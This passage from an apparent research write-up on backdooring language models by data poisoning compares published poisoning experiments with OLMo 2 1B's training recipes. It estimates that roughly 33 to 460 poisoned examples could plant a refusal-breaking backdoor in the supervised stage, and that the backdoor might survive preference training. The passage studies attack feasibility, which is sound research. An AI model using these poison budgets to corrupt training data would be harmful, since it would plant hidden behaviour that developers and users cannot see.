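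A tenth of a percent was about 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues used to plant a gibberish backdoor. With 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the attack's success rate over 32 answers was 1.4%. This comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as many documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%. The attack clearly weakened with less poison, but because the corpus stayed the same size, we can't tell from this experiment whether the drop came from the smaller number of poisoned documents or their smaller share of the corpus.

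*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested poison at several points after pretraining, with one epoch per stage. Clean preference training removed the backdoor from the supervised stage entirely, even when the attacker had altered 4% of the refusals. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave an ASR of 92.8% on Qwen3 1.7B. Altering 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs gave 100%. (These percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so the two budgets don't hold the same number of examples.)

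One epoch of preference poisoning was enough, but at different settings from those in the recipes. The experiment used a learning rate of 0.000005 and a batch size of 16, while OLMo 2 1B's preference stage used 0.0000025 and 128. The ratio of learning rate to batch size was therefore 16 times higher in the experiment, and the lower learning rates in some of the Olmo 3 runs would widen the gap.

The same gap appears in research that trains unusual behaviours into models to study them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted behaviours in OLMo 2 1B in one epoch, either during the ordinary preference stage with a batch size of 128 or in a later separate run. Most of the separate runs used a batch size of 16, and many used a learning rate of 0.00001. Together, these settings give a ratio of learning rate to batch size 32 times that of OLMo's preference stage. According to the paper's subtitle,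 the results of interpretability research on such models depend strongly on how researchers train them. A backdoor planted in a short separate run may likewise differ from one that a model picks up during a long ordinary stage, even if both runs last one epoch.

### One recipe beside the tested conditions

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* gives both the dataset size and the training schedule for the supervised stage of OLMo 2 1B, which makes that stage a useful test case. The table compares it with the supervised poisoning experiments that trained for one or two epochs.

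| Quantity | OLMo 2 1B | Tested with poison | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 2 | 1 (Souly and colleagues), 2 (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Yes |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.00005, and a range of rates on Llama | Roughly |
| Decay | Linear to zero | Constant and linear on Llama | Yes |
| Batch size | 128 | 1, 16 and 32 | No, four times larger |
| Training examples | 861,812 | Up to 100,000 | No, about nine times larger |
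| Model size | 1 billion | 1.7 to 8 billion | No, slightly smaller |
| Clean refusals | Unknown | 1 or 49 per poison example | Unknown |

As a starting point, Souly and colleagues' formula for Llama predicts an ASR of 80% at about 35 poison examples with 861,812 training examples, compared with 34 poison examples with 100,000. The formula describes one epoch at a constant learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 32, so it needs three adjustments.

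OLMo's learning rate averages 0.000015 over the run, 3.3 times lower. This would multiply the number of poison examples needed by about 1.9 if that number follows the square-root relation, or by 3.3 if it is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The batch is four times larger, which with optimisers such as Adam might not change the number at all, or might multiply it by four. The second epoch could halve the number if repeated examples count as much as new ones, or it could have no effect.

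| Step | Best case for the attacker | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Formula at 861,812 examples | 35 | 35 |
| Lower average learning rate | × 1.9 | × 3.3 |
| Larger batch | × 1 | × 4 |
| Second epoch | ÷ 2 | ÷ 1 |
| Poison examples needed | about 33 | about 460 |

This is between 0.004% and 0.05% of the dataset. Even the worst case is within the 50 to 500 examples that Wan and colleagues assumed an attacker could insert. The limits aren't strict, because the adjustments come from different models and the formula is only a fit to one set of runs. They also apply only to a backdoor about as easy to learn as the one in the Llama experiment. For Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoor, the starting figure was at least 750 examples, and similar adjustments could raise it into the thousands.

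Batch size is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate. Researchers could test its effect with little compute by repeating the one-epoch Llama experiment with batches of 128 and changing nothing else.

The estimate stops at the end of supervised fine-tuning, but OLMo 2 1B then trained on 371,767 preference pairs. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training removed a backdoor of this kind, but all the pairs came from a harmlessness dataset and each one changed the weights much more. OLMo's preference data covers more than safety, and its training used a lower ratio of learning rate to batch size, so the backdoor might survive. Ai2 has released both datasets, so anyone with modest computing power could add the poison, run both stages as published and measure the ASR after each.
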